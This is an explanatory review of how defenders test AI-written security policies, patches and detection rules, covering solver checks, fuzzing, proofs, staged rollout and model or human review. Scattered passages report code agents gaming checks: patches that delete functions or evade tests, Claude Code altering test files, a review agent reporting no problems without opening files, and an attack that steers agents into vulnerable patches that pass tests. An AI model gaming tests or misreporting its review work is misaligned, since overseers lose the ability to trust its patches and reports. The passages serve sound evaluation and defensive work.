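| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% | 35.7% | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% | 39.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 99.2% | 46.9% | 25.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after training | 99.7% | 48.0% | 23.2% | 14.8% |

As with detection rules, valid syntax is weak evidence that a policy works. All four models failed the checks for excessive access more often than the checks for missing access, about three times as often in the case of Claude Opus 5.

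The trained models' lead is less impressive than it looks, because the test tasks came from the same 44 templates as the training tasks. Training may be more useful inside one organization, where the users and actions stay the same while the rules change. The smaller Qwen model solved 7.8% of an imaginary organization's tasks before seeing any examples from it, and 94.9% after training on 1,024. However, real organizations rarely have a thousand verified policies to train on.

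Vatsa, Shome and colleagues got a much higher success rate. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna wrote Cedar policies for 200 requirements, and a solver compared each with a reference policy. The model's policy was equivalent to the reference in 132 cases, or 66.0%. An ordinary program produced the reference policies from structured specifications, so they didn't depend on a model's reading of the text. The researchers acknowledge that their requirements are more explicit than real ones, which probably made the task easier.

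The highest published rates come from an easier exercise. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers had each model explain an existing AWS policy in full, then rebuild the policy from that explanation in a fresh session. The nearly 600 policies were all based on 41 originals from user forums. Models without step-by-step reasoning produced an equivalent policy in 15.4% to 45.8% of cases, as checked with a solver. Most reasoning models did so in 86.4% to 93.7% of cases. Grok 3 did best, but Claude did much worse. Claude's explanations were consistent even when its policies were wrong, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a model has written the right policy. The best models' results are close to an upper limit for ordinary use, because few people describe the access they want as completely as this exercise required.

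Counterexamples from a solver help models correct their mistakes. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, an early version of the smaller Qwen model solved 42.9% of the tasks. The rate rose to 45.3% when the researchers told it only that a policy had failed and let it try again, and to 64.0% when they showed it the failed checks and the counterexamples. AutoCedar uses the same kind of feedback and also tells the model whether to tighten or loosen the policy. With AutoCedar, GPT-6-Luna matched the reference in 178 of the 200 cases (89.0%), up from 132.

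### Repairing and tightening existing policies

Defenders also need to fix policies they already have. Hall and colleagues collected 282 faulty AWS policies that users posted on a support forum. For each one, they generated a list of requests that the repaired policy had to allow or deny. The open model CodeLlama-7B had five attempts to repair each policy. With 10 requests per policy, it fully repaired 84.0% of the policies when a solver pointed out the faulty statements, and 48.2% when the model had to find them itself. With 50 requests, the rates fell to 2.5% and 0%.

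A repair counted as complete if it handled every listed request, so even the 84.0% is a test result, not a proof. The study doesn't count how many failed repairs were too permissive or too strict. Typical mistakes included dropping a condition on the user's network address and omitting a statement that denies access, both of which tend to widen access. The four models in the study had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what the leading models could do.

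*KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) bases policies on an application's behavior instead of a written request. The system summarizes the logs of software running on Kubernetes, and a model writes or tightens policies to permit only the activity in those logs. In tests on two applications, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 1.00 for writing new roles, which set who may take which actions, and 0.96 for tightening network policies, which set which parts of an application may communicate. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.79 for writing new network policies. F1 scores don't show whether unneeded permissions or missing ones were more common.

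Logs also don't show everything a program needs. If the library restores a backup once a year to check that it works, a month of logs won't include that job, and a policy based on those logs would block it.

Work on AI-written firewall rules relies on checks on the model's output. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) proposes a filter for dangerous patterns, such as a rule that lets any machine connect to any other. In *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (2025), network operators review the output after every round. A filter can stop the most obvious mistakes, but it would miss an error like the one in the payment policy, where every rule looks specific but a condition is missing.

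### When the stated intention is wrong

A solver can prove that a policy matches a stated intention, but not that the statement describes what the organization wanted. AutoCedar, for example, breaks a requirement into short conditions, has a person or a model approve each one, and calculates the floors and ceilings from them. In the test with 200 requirements, three runs didn't finish. The other 197 runs produced policies that passed all the solver's checks, but 19 of those policies differed from the reference policy.

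The stated intention was wrong in all 19 of those cases. In 16, the floor required access that the reference policy denies, so any policy that passed had to be too permissive. In two, the ceiling was too low, and one case had both faults. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues did not test whether people would have caught these errors when approving the conditions.

The mistake can occur even before anyone writes a rule. In the researchers' example, a musician shares an album through an app and lets band members download it. If the app's data records that a user is a "band member" but not which band they belong to, a member of any band can download the album. Every later check uses the same data, so the policy will still pass the solver's check.

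Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a model may do better when it helped write the requirements it is tested on. GPT-5.5 wrote the test's requirements and helped generate its checks, and the researchers reviewed only a sample of them. They therefore left GPT-5.5 out of their comparison but published its score. It solved 38.1% of the tasks, more than the newer GPT-6 Astra, even though 17% of GPT-5.5's policies weren't valid. Among valid policies, 46% of GPT-5.5's were correct, compared with 34% of GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-5.5 may have interpreted ambiguous sentences the same way when it generated the checks and when it wrote the policies. If so, the checks rejected some reasonable interpretations by other models and accepted some of GPT-5.5's misreadings.

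In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), models did nearly all the work. The study started with 88 safety rules for AI agents that handle medical records, which other researchers had drafted using GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro translated the rules into Cedar, Cedar's tools checked for invalid or contradictory rules, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the policy matched the original rules.

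Mondl and colleagues then applied the policy to recordings of agents at work. During ordinary tasks, it blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. The researchers count a high block rate as a success because it shows their policy enforces more of the 88 rules than an earlier hand-written version. But a policy that denied every change would have scored even higher. The most frequent blocks came from rules requiring agents to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before each change. The translation may therefore have been accurate but the rules impractical for these tasks.

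A policy this strict can still be unsafe, even though users notice it at once. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to switch the protection off entirely when a policy stops agents from doing useful work.

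## How can defenders test AI-written defenses before relying on them?

Defenders can run several checks on an AI-written patch to catch different mistakes, but in everyday use no automatic check can show that a patch is correct. In an October 2026 experiment, 98 patches withstood renewed attacks and passed automatic tests and a review by two people, but 22 of them still left open an attack route that the official fix closes. Detection rules and security policies also need testing on real activity, because logs contain cases that nobody thought to test.

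### Six checks for a patch

These checks run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What it rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The program compiles | Invalid code | A patch that does nothing |
| The original PoC no longer works | A patch with no effect on the known case | A patch that blocks only that input |
| Fuzzing finds no related input that works | Many narrow patches | A patch that deletes the feature |
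| The project's existing tests pass | Damage to behavior that the tests cover | Damage to anything else |
| Outputs on ordinary inputs are unchanged | Most accidental changes | A hole that ordinary inputs never reach |
| A formal proof holds | Every violation of the stated property | Mistakes that the property doesn't mention |

The order is only rough because the checks test for two different things. Fuzzing and rerunning the PoC show whether the hole is closed, while the project's tests and the comparison of outputs show whether the program still works.

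The faulty patch for the library's website, which checks the length of a name in the web form but not in the copying routine, can pass five of the six checks. It compiles, stops the overlong name, passes the existing tests and doesn't affect ordinary names. Fuzzing the form finds nothing wrong, and a fuzzer would find the hole only if someone had also connected it to the spreadsheet import tool. Trying to prove that the copying routine never writes more than 64 characters, whichever part of the program calls it, would expose the mistake because the proof would fail.

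### What the weaker checks let through

Older models often failed the first two checks. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 23 Python flaws, giving them the vulnerable files and asking them to find each flaw and write a patch. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded on 5 of the 23, and the average success rate was about 7%. DeepSeek V3 found no vulnerability in 87% of cases, and GPT-4o never wrote a patch that applied cleanly to the code.

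A repair counted as a success if the original exploit worked on the old program and failed on the patched one when run in otherwise identical environments. Testing both versions is good practice because an exploit can also fail when a software component is missing, and a defender who tests only the patched program may mistake that failure for a successful repair.

Wang and colleagues consider their test stringent because it uses a complete attack, whereas many benchmarks use an input that only triggers the flaw. A working exploit is better evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but an exploit that fails after patching is weaker evidence that the flaw is gone, because a patch can block the last step of an attack and leave the original mistake in place. The low scores are therefore better evidence that the 2025 models were weak than that the test was strict.

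Fuzzing catches some narrow patches, but a short run misses many others. Meta tested several models on AutoPatchBench, its 2025 benchmark, using 113 flaws in C and C++ programs. The models produced patches that compiled and stopped the crash for about 60% of the flaws. Only 5% to 11% of the flaws had a patch that also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and a comparison with the reference patch.

The models and the patching program were simple by current standards, so the more lasting result is what Meta learned about the checks. Security experts read 44 patches by the model Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing:

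| Experts' verdict | Passed the comparison | Failed the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong | 7 | 32 |

The comparison caught 32 of the 39 wrong patches that fuzzing had missed. It rejected none of the five correct patches, but five are too few to show that it rarely rejects correct ones. Of the 12 patches that passed every check, 7 were wrong.

The comparison, called differential testing, feeds the same inputs to two versions of the program, one with the model's patch and one with the reference patch. It stops both at a matching point after the patched code has run and compares the values of their variables. It runs each input three times to identify and ignore values that vary by chance. In some cases, the original PoC never reached the matching point in the reference version, so there were no values to compare. If both versions timed out, the method treated them as equivalent.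 PatchBench's combination of checks is stricter, but it still accepted some partial fixes.

A project's existing tests also miss many bad patches, because they were written before anyone knew about the flaw. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested three repair systems on 209 flaws, using GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the project's existing tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the tests that the maintainers had added with their own fixes.

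Some of those patches may still have fixed the vulnerability, but passing the new tests didn't prove that a patch was good either. Yu and colleagues read all 1,702 patches that passed and found 172 that evaded a check instead of repairing the program. That left 1,530 acceptable patches, or 52% of the patches by these 2025 models that had passed both the PoC and the existing tests.

Asking for more patches doesn't always help. For 28% of the flaws, the systems wrote patches that passed the PoC and the existing tests, but every one of them failed the maintainers' new tests, so a team choosing among them would have had no good option. The share of false passes was high for flaws with a standard remedy, such as a missing bounds check, perhaps because the models add the usual check without looking for the underlying mistake.

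Passing tests is even weaker evidence if someone has tampered with the agent's work. Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *When “Correct” Is Not Safe* that attackers can lead code agents to write patches that pass every test yet contain a vulnerability.

### What a proof adds

A formal proof, like a solver's check of a security policy, covers every possible input. People rarely used such proofs because experts took so long to write them, but models have greatly reduced the work. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software.

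Nobody has to trust the model that wrote such a proof, because a separate program can check every step. The Claude proofs also apply to compiled code, which is what the computer runs, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly.

A proof covers only the property it establishes, so a defender still needs tests of normal behavior. For example, the proof that the library's copying routine never writes more than 64 characters would still hold if the routine rejected every name. The Claude project verified existing libraries, not AI-written patches, so its results don't show how often a model could prove a new patch safe in time for an urgent release.

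### When no reference patch exists

The strictest checks in the research compare a patch with a known good fix or run tests that the maintainers wrote for that fix. Defenders can't use either check on a newly discovered flaw, because no such fix or tests exist yet.

*PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that patches flaws as a fuzzer finds them. The researchers concluded that automated checks can establish whether a patch is plausible, but not whether it is correct. Some of their agents quickly wrote patches that deleted a function or made it return early, and these passed the checks in projects with few tests. The system submits the first patch that passes, so the researchers put the more accurate agents first, which makes the submitted patch more likely to be correct but doesn't verify that it is.

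Their system also tests each new patch on the crashing inputs behind its earlier patches. If the new patch also stops an earlier patch's crashes, the system merges the two, assuming they address the same root cause. This provides extra test cases with little added work. But a patch that deletes a whole feature would stop every crash in it, so the method could favor a bad patch like this unless the tests cover that feature.

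The usual fallback is to compare the patched program with the vulnerable version, which is always available. CodeMender, Google DeepMind's patching agent, uses a language model to highlight differences between the original and modified code and look for unintended effects, while other tools apply fuzzing, differential testing and solvers (Google DeepMind, 2025). Such checks will matter more as automatic patching spreads. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) presents automated patches as a way for OSS-Fuzz to reduce the work it creates for maintainers.

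Comparing a patched program with the vulnerable version is a poor test when the right fix changes what the program does. The correct repair for the Log4j variant in the AI Cyber Challenge was to turn off a dangerous lookup feature. That patch looks like a regression (a change that breaks something that used to work) when compared with the old program. A patch that leaves most of the feature running looks safer, and one that does nothing matches the old program perfectly.

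The old version also can't show what the program should return for inputs that used to crash it. After fixing PHP's `range()` function, the maintainers added a test that calls it with 9.9 and the text "0". This call used to crash, and the test lists the correct output, ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. The faulty AI-written patch raises an error instead, which looks like an improvement to anyone who knows only the old version.

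Yu and colleagues found that developers usually create such tests by running the PoC on the repaired program and recording the result, which requires a good repair. Without one, a defender can use the program's documentation to write down what the PoC input should produce before asking a model for a patch. AI systems tend to lack this kind of knowledge. Wheeler's guide compares them to junior developers, who write straightforward code well but struggle to apply local context. The guide includes tips on verifying fixes and warns that they improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it.

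### Attacking the patch again

A defender can also attack the patched program and use the attacks that succeed to improve the patch. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 101 known flaws in Java, C and C++ programs.

A human-written fix shows why defenders need to test AI-written defenses before relying on them. In 2016, the maintainers of plexus-utils, a Java library, tried to stop archives from unpacking files outside a chosen folder. Their patch checked only that each file's destination began with the folder's name, so it also allowed files into a neighboring folder with a longer name that started the same way. The patch stopped the original proof-of-concept attack, but the maintainers didn't close the remaining gap until 2025.

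P2Patch uses two agents and repeats a short cycle:

1. The first agent turns a vulnerability report into a working PoC.
2. The second agent changes the program until the PoC fails.
3. The first agent attacks the patched program through the same flaw.
4. If an attack works, it becomes a permanent requirement, and the second agent must improve the patch.

The cycle ends when the first agent finds no new bypass or after four rounds of attack. P2Patch then replays all the earlier attacks to check whether a late change has reopened an old hole.

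A control program, rather than either agent, runs each PoC and records whether it worked, failed or gave no clear result. A timeout or a failed build counts as unclear, because otherwise an agent could get credit for breaking the test. The control program also undoes any changes the attacking agent makes to the product's code or the patching agent makes to the PoCs. This prevents the kind of cheating that Xu and colleagues saw when Claude Code modified test files.

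The researchers compared P2Patch with a single repair attempt by the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which received the same vulnerability report but no PoC. To score the final patches, they wrote 390 PoCs by hand and hid them from the agents. The official fixes block 324 of these and leave 66 open. For each flaw, the score was:

```
coverage = hidden PoCs the patch blocks ÷ hidden PoCs with a clear result
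```

| Average per flaw | One attempt | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of PoCs that the official fix blocks | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Coverage of PoCs that the official fix leaves open | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Cost | $0.45 | $2.09 |

In 41 of the 101 runs, the first agent got past a patch that had already stopped the original PoC. A team that tested only the original PoC would have accepted all 41 patches. Some of the bypasses may be variations on one another, because the control program rejected exact repeats but did not check whether an attack was truly new.

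Most of the gain came from the repeated attacks. Supplying a PoC before the first patch raised coverage of the routes that the official fix closes by 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The attacks added another 3.8 points and never lowered the score for any flaw. A PoC can even make a patch narrower. For one Java flaw, the agent that had a PoC repaired only the route the PoC used, while the agent without one repaired several.

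On the routes that the official fix closes, P2Patch did better than the single attempt for 17 flaws, worse for 3 and the same for 81. It produced accepted patches for 98 flaws. For 76 of these, the patch blocked every hidden PoC that used those routes, but the other 22 still had a known hole. In four runs, P2Patch was still finding new bypasses when it reached the limit of four rounds. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore describe the method as "bounded hardening, not proof".

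Their hidden PoCs also show that blocking a single crashing input is weak evidence that a patch works. LoopRepair, an earlier repair system, reported patches for 30 of 40 flaws, and each patch had passed the system's own check with one crashing input. Of the 39 flaws the researchers could score, only 10 had a patch that blocked every hidden PoC the official fix blocks.

The results depend on the model. The open model GLM 5.2 reached 92.1% and 79.5% on the two coverage measures with the same method. GPT-5.6-luna got only 66 patches accepted, and human reviewers rejected 26 others that had passed all the automatic checks.

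For 40 of the 101 flaws, the researchers found that the official fix had also left at least one route open. Maintainers later closed 14 of these gaps. A defender who has a reference patch should therefore attack that patch too.

### Replaying rules on past activity

Defenders usually have long logs of real events, and running a new detection rule on them shows how many alerts it would have raised. This test needs logs that nobody used to write or tune the rule. If a model adjusts a rule until it raises no alerts on January's logs, that result doesn't show how many alerts the rule would raise in February.

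The size of the record limits what a clean result can show. If a rule raises no false alerts on *n* harmless events, a standard approximation gives the highest false positive rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

```
highest plausible false positive rate ≈ 3 ÷ n
```

Ten of the AI-written rules in Sublime Security's test raised no false alerts on roughly 42,000 harmless emails. By this formula, each could still raise about 70 false alerts per million. To rule out a rate above 10 per million, the company would need to see no false alerts on 300,000 harmless emails. The formula assumes independent events, but many logged events are near copies of one another, so the true uncertainty is greater.

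Replay is less useful for finding missed attacks, because most organizations have few confirmed attacks in their logs. They can also stage attacks in an isolated network, as Cai and colleagues did, and check whether the rule raises an alert.

A rule that does well on past logs can then run in alert-only mode, where it notifies analysts but blocks nothing. The analysts learn how much work the rule creates, and a mistake doesn't lock anyone out. The trial should last long enough to include monthly and yearly jobs, which otherwise look suspicious the first time they run.

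Defenders can try out a new security policy by letting the old one continue to make the decisions while the system records what the new one would have denied. This finds missing permissions before they interrupt anyone's work. It doesn't find excessive permissions, because a policy that allows everything produces no denials to record. A better test for excessive permissions is a solver that compares the policy with the maximum access it should allow.

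### Staged rollout and rollback

A staged rollout sends a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if those machines keep working. The CrowdStrike outage shows why this matters for detection content as well as programs. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike updated Falcon, its attack-detection software, and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

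The update was detection content, data that Falcon uses to identify threats. A detection rule doesn't change the program it monitors, but it can crash the software that reads it. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where a crash stops the whole computer. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the content relied on 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory it should not have used. Earlier tests missed the mismatch partly because their content accepted any value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike did not attribute the fault to AI.

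CrowdStrike had sent the content to its customers without a staged rollout, which it has since introduced for such updates. The chance that a first group of *n* machines reveals a fault depends on the share *p* of all machines that the fault affects:

```
chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If a fault affects 1% of machines, testing on 100 machines first has a 63% chance of revealing it, and testing on 300 has a 95% chance. The CrowdStrike fault crashed nearly every vulnerable machine that received the update, so testing on a handful would have been enough to reveal it. These figures assume that the test machines resemble the rest. A trial on technicians' laptops, for example, may not reveal a fault that affects the computers running a hospital's scanners.

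In October 2024, CISA, the FBI and Australia's cybersecurity agency advised software makers to follow the same sequence, using an update internally first, then releasing it to a small group of customers, and then widening the release while watching for faults. Organizations can repeat the process on their own machines, since the maker can't test every combination of software its customers run.

A staged rollout, like everyday use, reveals only mistakes that disrupt something, so defenders need to test for missed attacks and remaining holes before the rollout starts.

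Defenders also need a way to undo the change. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty content after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. A rollback plan should therefore work on a machine that has already failed.

Rolling back has different consequences for each of the three kinds of defense. Withdrawing an alert-only rule loses some detection, and restoring an old policy may bring back excessive access. Withdrawing a patch reopens the vulnerability, when attackers may already have studied the patch to find the flaw. Each stage of a rollout also leaves some machines exposed for longer. During an active attack, a team can reasonably rush out an alert-only rule that it can switch off in seconds, then test the patch while the rule is running.

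## Can a second model or a human reviewer catch what tests miss?

Reviewers, whether models or people, catch some mistakes that tests miss, but they overlook many others. In a 2026 experiment, two different models together found 57% of planted errors, while one model reviewing twice found 43%. The main experiment on people who review AI-written security patches measured which patches they prefer, not how often they notice a bad one. Review also takes time, and the volunteers who maintain much open-source software have little to spare.

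### A model reviewing its own code

The simplest second check is to ask the model that wrote the code to review it. Blain and Noiseux (2026) tried this with five models in *Broken by Default*. Each wrote programs for 50 security-sensitive tasks, and a solver found inputs that trigger a flaw in 90 of the 250 programs.

In a typical case, a program reserves memory for a list of numbers at four bytes each, without checking how long the list is. Computers that use 32-bit arithmetic start again from zero at 2^32, so a very long list produces a very small total:

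```
n     = 2^30 + 1   (about a billion numbers)
n × 4 = 2^32 + 4   (stored as 4)
```

The program then reserves 4 bytes and writes about four billion. The remedy is to check *n* before multiplying.

The researchers gave each model flawed programs it had written and asked it to review them for security vulnerabilities. One review timed out. In the other 89, the models flagged 70 programs as vulnerable and missed 19, or 21%.

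| Model | Own flawed programs it recognized |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 |

A separate review seems to help more than telling the models at the start to write secure code, which lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The review also did far better than six conventional analysis tools, which together flagged 2 of the 90 programs. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the solver-based tool that found the flaws, so they had an interest in showing that rival tools miss them. That interest matters less for the models' review results.

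The 79% measures recall. A model that called every program vulnerable would score 100%, so Mistral Large's perfect result means little without its false positive rate on safe programs. Some of the 19 misses may be defensible, because the overflow in the example would not happen on a machine that calculates memory sizes with 64 bits.

These are textbook flaws, and the models are old. In the 1Password study, the newer models used as graders did much worse on a subtler mistake, missing most copies of the kernel maintainers' off-by-one error. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but a model that spots missing overflow checks may still miss a count that is wrong by one.

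### Adding a review by another model

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared having a model review its own work with having a different model review it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in all, such as a wrong fact, an internal contradiction or a missing function. The reviewers were Opus 4.6 itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten sets of conditions and used a program to match the findings to the planted errors. Song later excluded 44 sessions because the call to the model had failed or the records were doubtful.

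No single review did well. GPT-5.4 had an average F1 score of 32.3%, and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%. Opus 4.6 scored 28.6% in a fresh session, where it saw only the finished work, and 27.1% in the session where it had written the work. None of the other three scores differs significantly from the fresh-session score. When Opus 4.6 reviewed the work a second time in the same session, its score fell to 21.7%, significantly below the fresh-session score, so telling a model to look again is a poor substitute for a new review.

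Pairs of reviews found more. These are the results from the first run, in which all the reviewers saw only the work and not the original request:

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Opus 4.6 | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two by Opus 4.6 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by each model | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair's advantage over two Opus reviews is statistically significant. It also held in the other runs, where mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and Opus pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%.

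However, one review by GPT-5.4 found as many errors as two by Opus 4.6, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the stronger reviewer. Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces of work where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a gap that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a better one. The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Their combined total was 85, but it would have been about 96 if they had missed errors independently.

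The scoring may have favored the mixed pair. The study was in Korean and its matching program looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may not have credited some of their correct findings. It could also credit a finding that pointed to the right line but described the wrong problem. Song did not check the matches by hand, and the records of the Opus reviews don't include the raw output needed to do so.

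The result is also hard to apply to security patches, because only ten of the 30 pieces were code and most of the error types have little to do with security. Opus 4.6 had a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4 on the code (40.7% against 37.2%) but a lower one on the tutorials (24.5% against 42.1%). Song tentatively recommends same-model review for projects that are mostly code, but ten modules are weak evidence for that advice, and Song did not test the difference for significance.

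A second reviewer also produces more to read. About seven in ten findings by either model matched no planted error, though some may have been real defects. Severity labels were little help in sorting the findings. The GPT and Gemini reviewers rated 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but gave the same ratings to 55% of the unmatched ones. Some unmatched findings reflected gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 cases, a model reported that a feature or tool in Opus's work did not exist.

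### Review agents and real vulnerabilities

Two Airbnb engineers, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), ran a test closer to a defender's daily work in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*. They used vulnerabilities that Airbnb had fixed in its own software after reports from outside researchers, hired security firms and company engineers.

The engineers tested three models on two tasks. In the first, the agent reviewed the pull request that had introduced a vulnerability. A model proposed the likely pull request for each vulnerability, and one of the engineers confirmed it by hand, which left 40 cases. In the second task, which had 49 cases, the agent searched the repository as it stood just before the fix. The engineers did not tell the agents that a vulnerability was present.

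| Model | Flaws found in pull requests | Flaws found in repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

All of these flaws had reached Airbnb's live software, so they had passed whatever checks the company used at the time. An agent that catches half of them would be a useful addition. But the results don't show that agents review better than people, because the sample leaves out every flaw that people caught before release.

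The records of the agents' work help explain the misses. For 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus 4.7 reported no problems without opening any files. Most of these pull requests were small, such as a one-line change to a parameter or a new setting. This is worrying for anyone who wants a model to review patches, which are often just as short. The instructions may be partly responsible, since they told the agents to prefer missing a theoretical issue to raising a false alarm. All three models explored about twice as much when asked to audit a whole repository.

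The models also failed in different ways. In one pull request, both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 noticed that a service bypassed a permission check. Sonnet 4.6 called this an unconventional way to write the code, but GPT-5.5 concluded that anyone could use it to perform a privileged action. In three other cases, GPT-5.5 read a file containing a well-known dangerous function call and reported nothing, whereas Sonnet 4.6 reliably flagged such calls. A team might catch more flaws by using both models, but Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri give no combined catch rate.

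All three models consistently missed four kinds of flaw:

- errors in business rules, and requests that use up a system's resources
- known vulnerabilities in outside libraries
- responses that reveal data meant for internal use
- user input that passes through several services before it does harm

Some of these depend on facts that aren't in the code, such as which data is confidential or which library versions are unsafe. A third model would probably miss them too unless someone gave it that information.

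GPT-5.5 judged each review by reading the agent's findings alongside the original vulnerability report and deciding whether acting on them would have largely removed the problem. It could not decide on 7 of Sonnet 4.6's 40 pull requests, compared with one for each of the other two models. Counting all seven as successes would raise Sonnet 4.6 from 13 flaws caught to 20, one behind GPT-5.5's 21. The apparent gap between the two could therefore be largely due to these undecided cases. GPT-5.5 also graded its own findings, and the engineers have not compared its verdicts with human ones on a large scale.

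The ranking of the models is also statistically tentative, because only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The study measured only recall. When Sonnet 4.6 missed the known flaw in a repository, it reported an average of five other problems, and nobody established how many were real.

### What people look for in a patch

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, ran a controlled experiment with master's students from three European universities and professionals from three companies. The final sample was 93 people, 79 students and 14 professionals, after excluding those who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks.

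Participants each saw four real vulnerabilities in Java programs. One came from the same kind of mistake as the flawed fix in plexus-utils, a check that compares only the start of a folder's name. For each vulnerability, participants compared two patches, one by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without knowing that models had written them. They rated both, chose one and explained why.

The researchers then told the participant, falsely, that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them choose again. Models had written both patches. Half the time, the researchers gave the "human" label to the patch the participant had first chosen.

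| Label on the chosen patch | Students who switched | Professionals who switched | All who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 12 of 186 (6.5%) |
| AI | 30 of 158 (19.0%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

The code was the same under either label, so the difference between 6.5% and 17.2% shows a bias against AI-written patches. The difference came entirely from the students. The professionals switched only four times, too few to show whether they shared the bias. Suspicion of AI could be useful if it made reviewers read more closely, but a contributor could avoid it by submitting a model's patch under their own name.

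Participants did care about security. They mentioned it in 45% of their explanations, more often than how easy the patch was to understand (36%) or how well it handled errors and kept the program working (31%). In their ratings, how well they understood a fix predicted their choice about as strongly as whether they believed it removed the vulnerability. At the end, 86% said readability had influenced them, and 82% said the code comments had.

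Professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for students. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken security for granted because they knew the patches had passed the relevant tests. That would be risky in ordinary work, where many patches that pass their tests are wrong. Reviewers can't rely on clear comments either, because a model can explain a mistake fluently, as Claude did with the AWS policies.

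The experiment can't show whether people would catch a bad patch, because it didn't include any. The researchers had checked all eight patches by hand and believed that each fixed its vulnerability without changing the program's behavior. They propose a follow-up in which some participants receive plausible but incorrect patches.

Studies in which experts reviewed patches suggest that expert review catches many bad patches but can't guarantee the rest. In the AI Cyber Challenge comparison, two experts rejected 20 of 53 patches that had passed every automated check. In the test of P2Patch, two people accepted 98 patches, but 22 of those left open an attack route that the official fix closes. These reviewers were looking for faults as part of their research, and a maintainer with a long queue may be less thorough. Security policies are also hard to judge by reading, as the test with an AWS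 policy showed.

### Should agents replace human reviewers?

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that mandatory human review of routine code changes should end. He says agents can now find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team informed more cheaply than human reviewers can. According to the essay, people who must approve AI-written code end up approving it without checking it closely, because it looks right, the tests pass and close checking takes too much effort. Developers at large organizations already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, so the review queue will grow if models write code faster.

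This criticism is partly fair, since reviewers do favor code that is easy to read, and the Airbnb flaws got into live software despite the company's checks. But weak human review doesn't make agents an adequate replacement. The essay presents no new data and relies mainly on SWE-bench, a benchmark on which agents repair reported bugs and must pass the project's tests. Yu and colleagues found that passing such tests is weak evidence that a security patch works.

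The review experiments are more relevant but less encouraging. The best agent missed almost half of the flaws in Airbnb's pull requests. Agent reviews can also vary between runs, although Monperrus describes them as consistent and deterministic. In Song's experiment, three runs of the same review by Opus 4.6 found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors, so a team that runs only one review can't tell whether it got a good run or a bad one.

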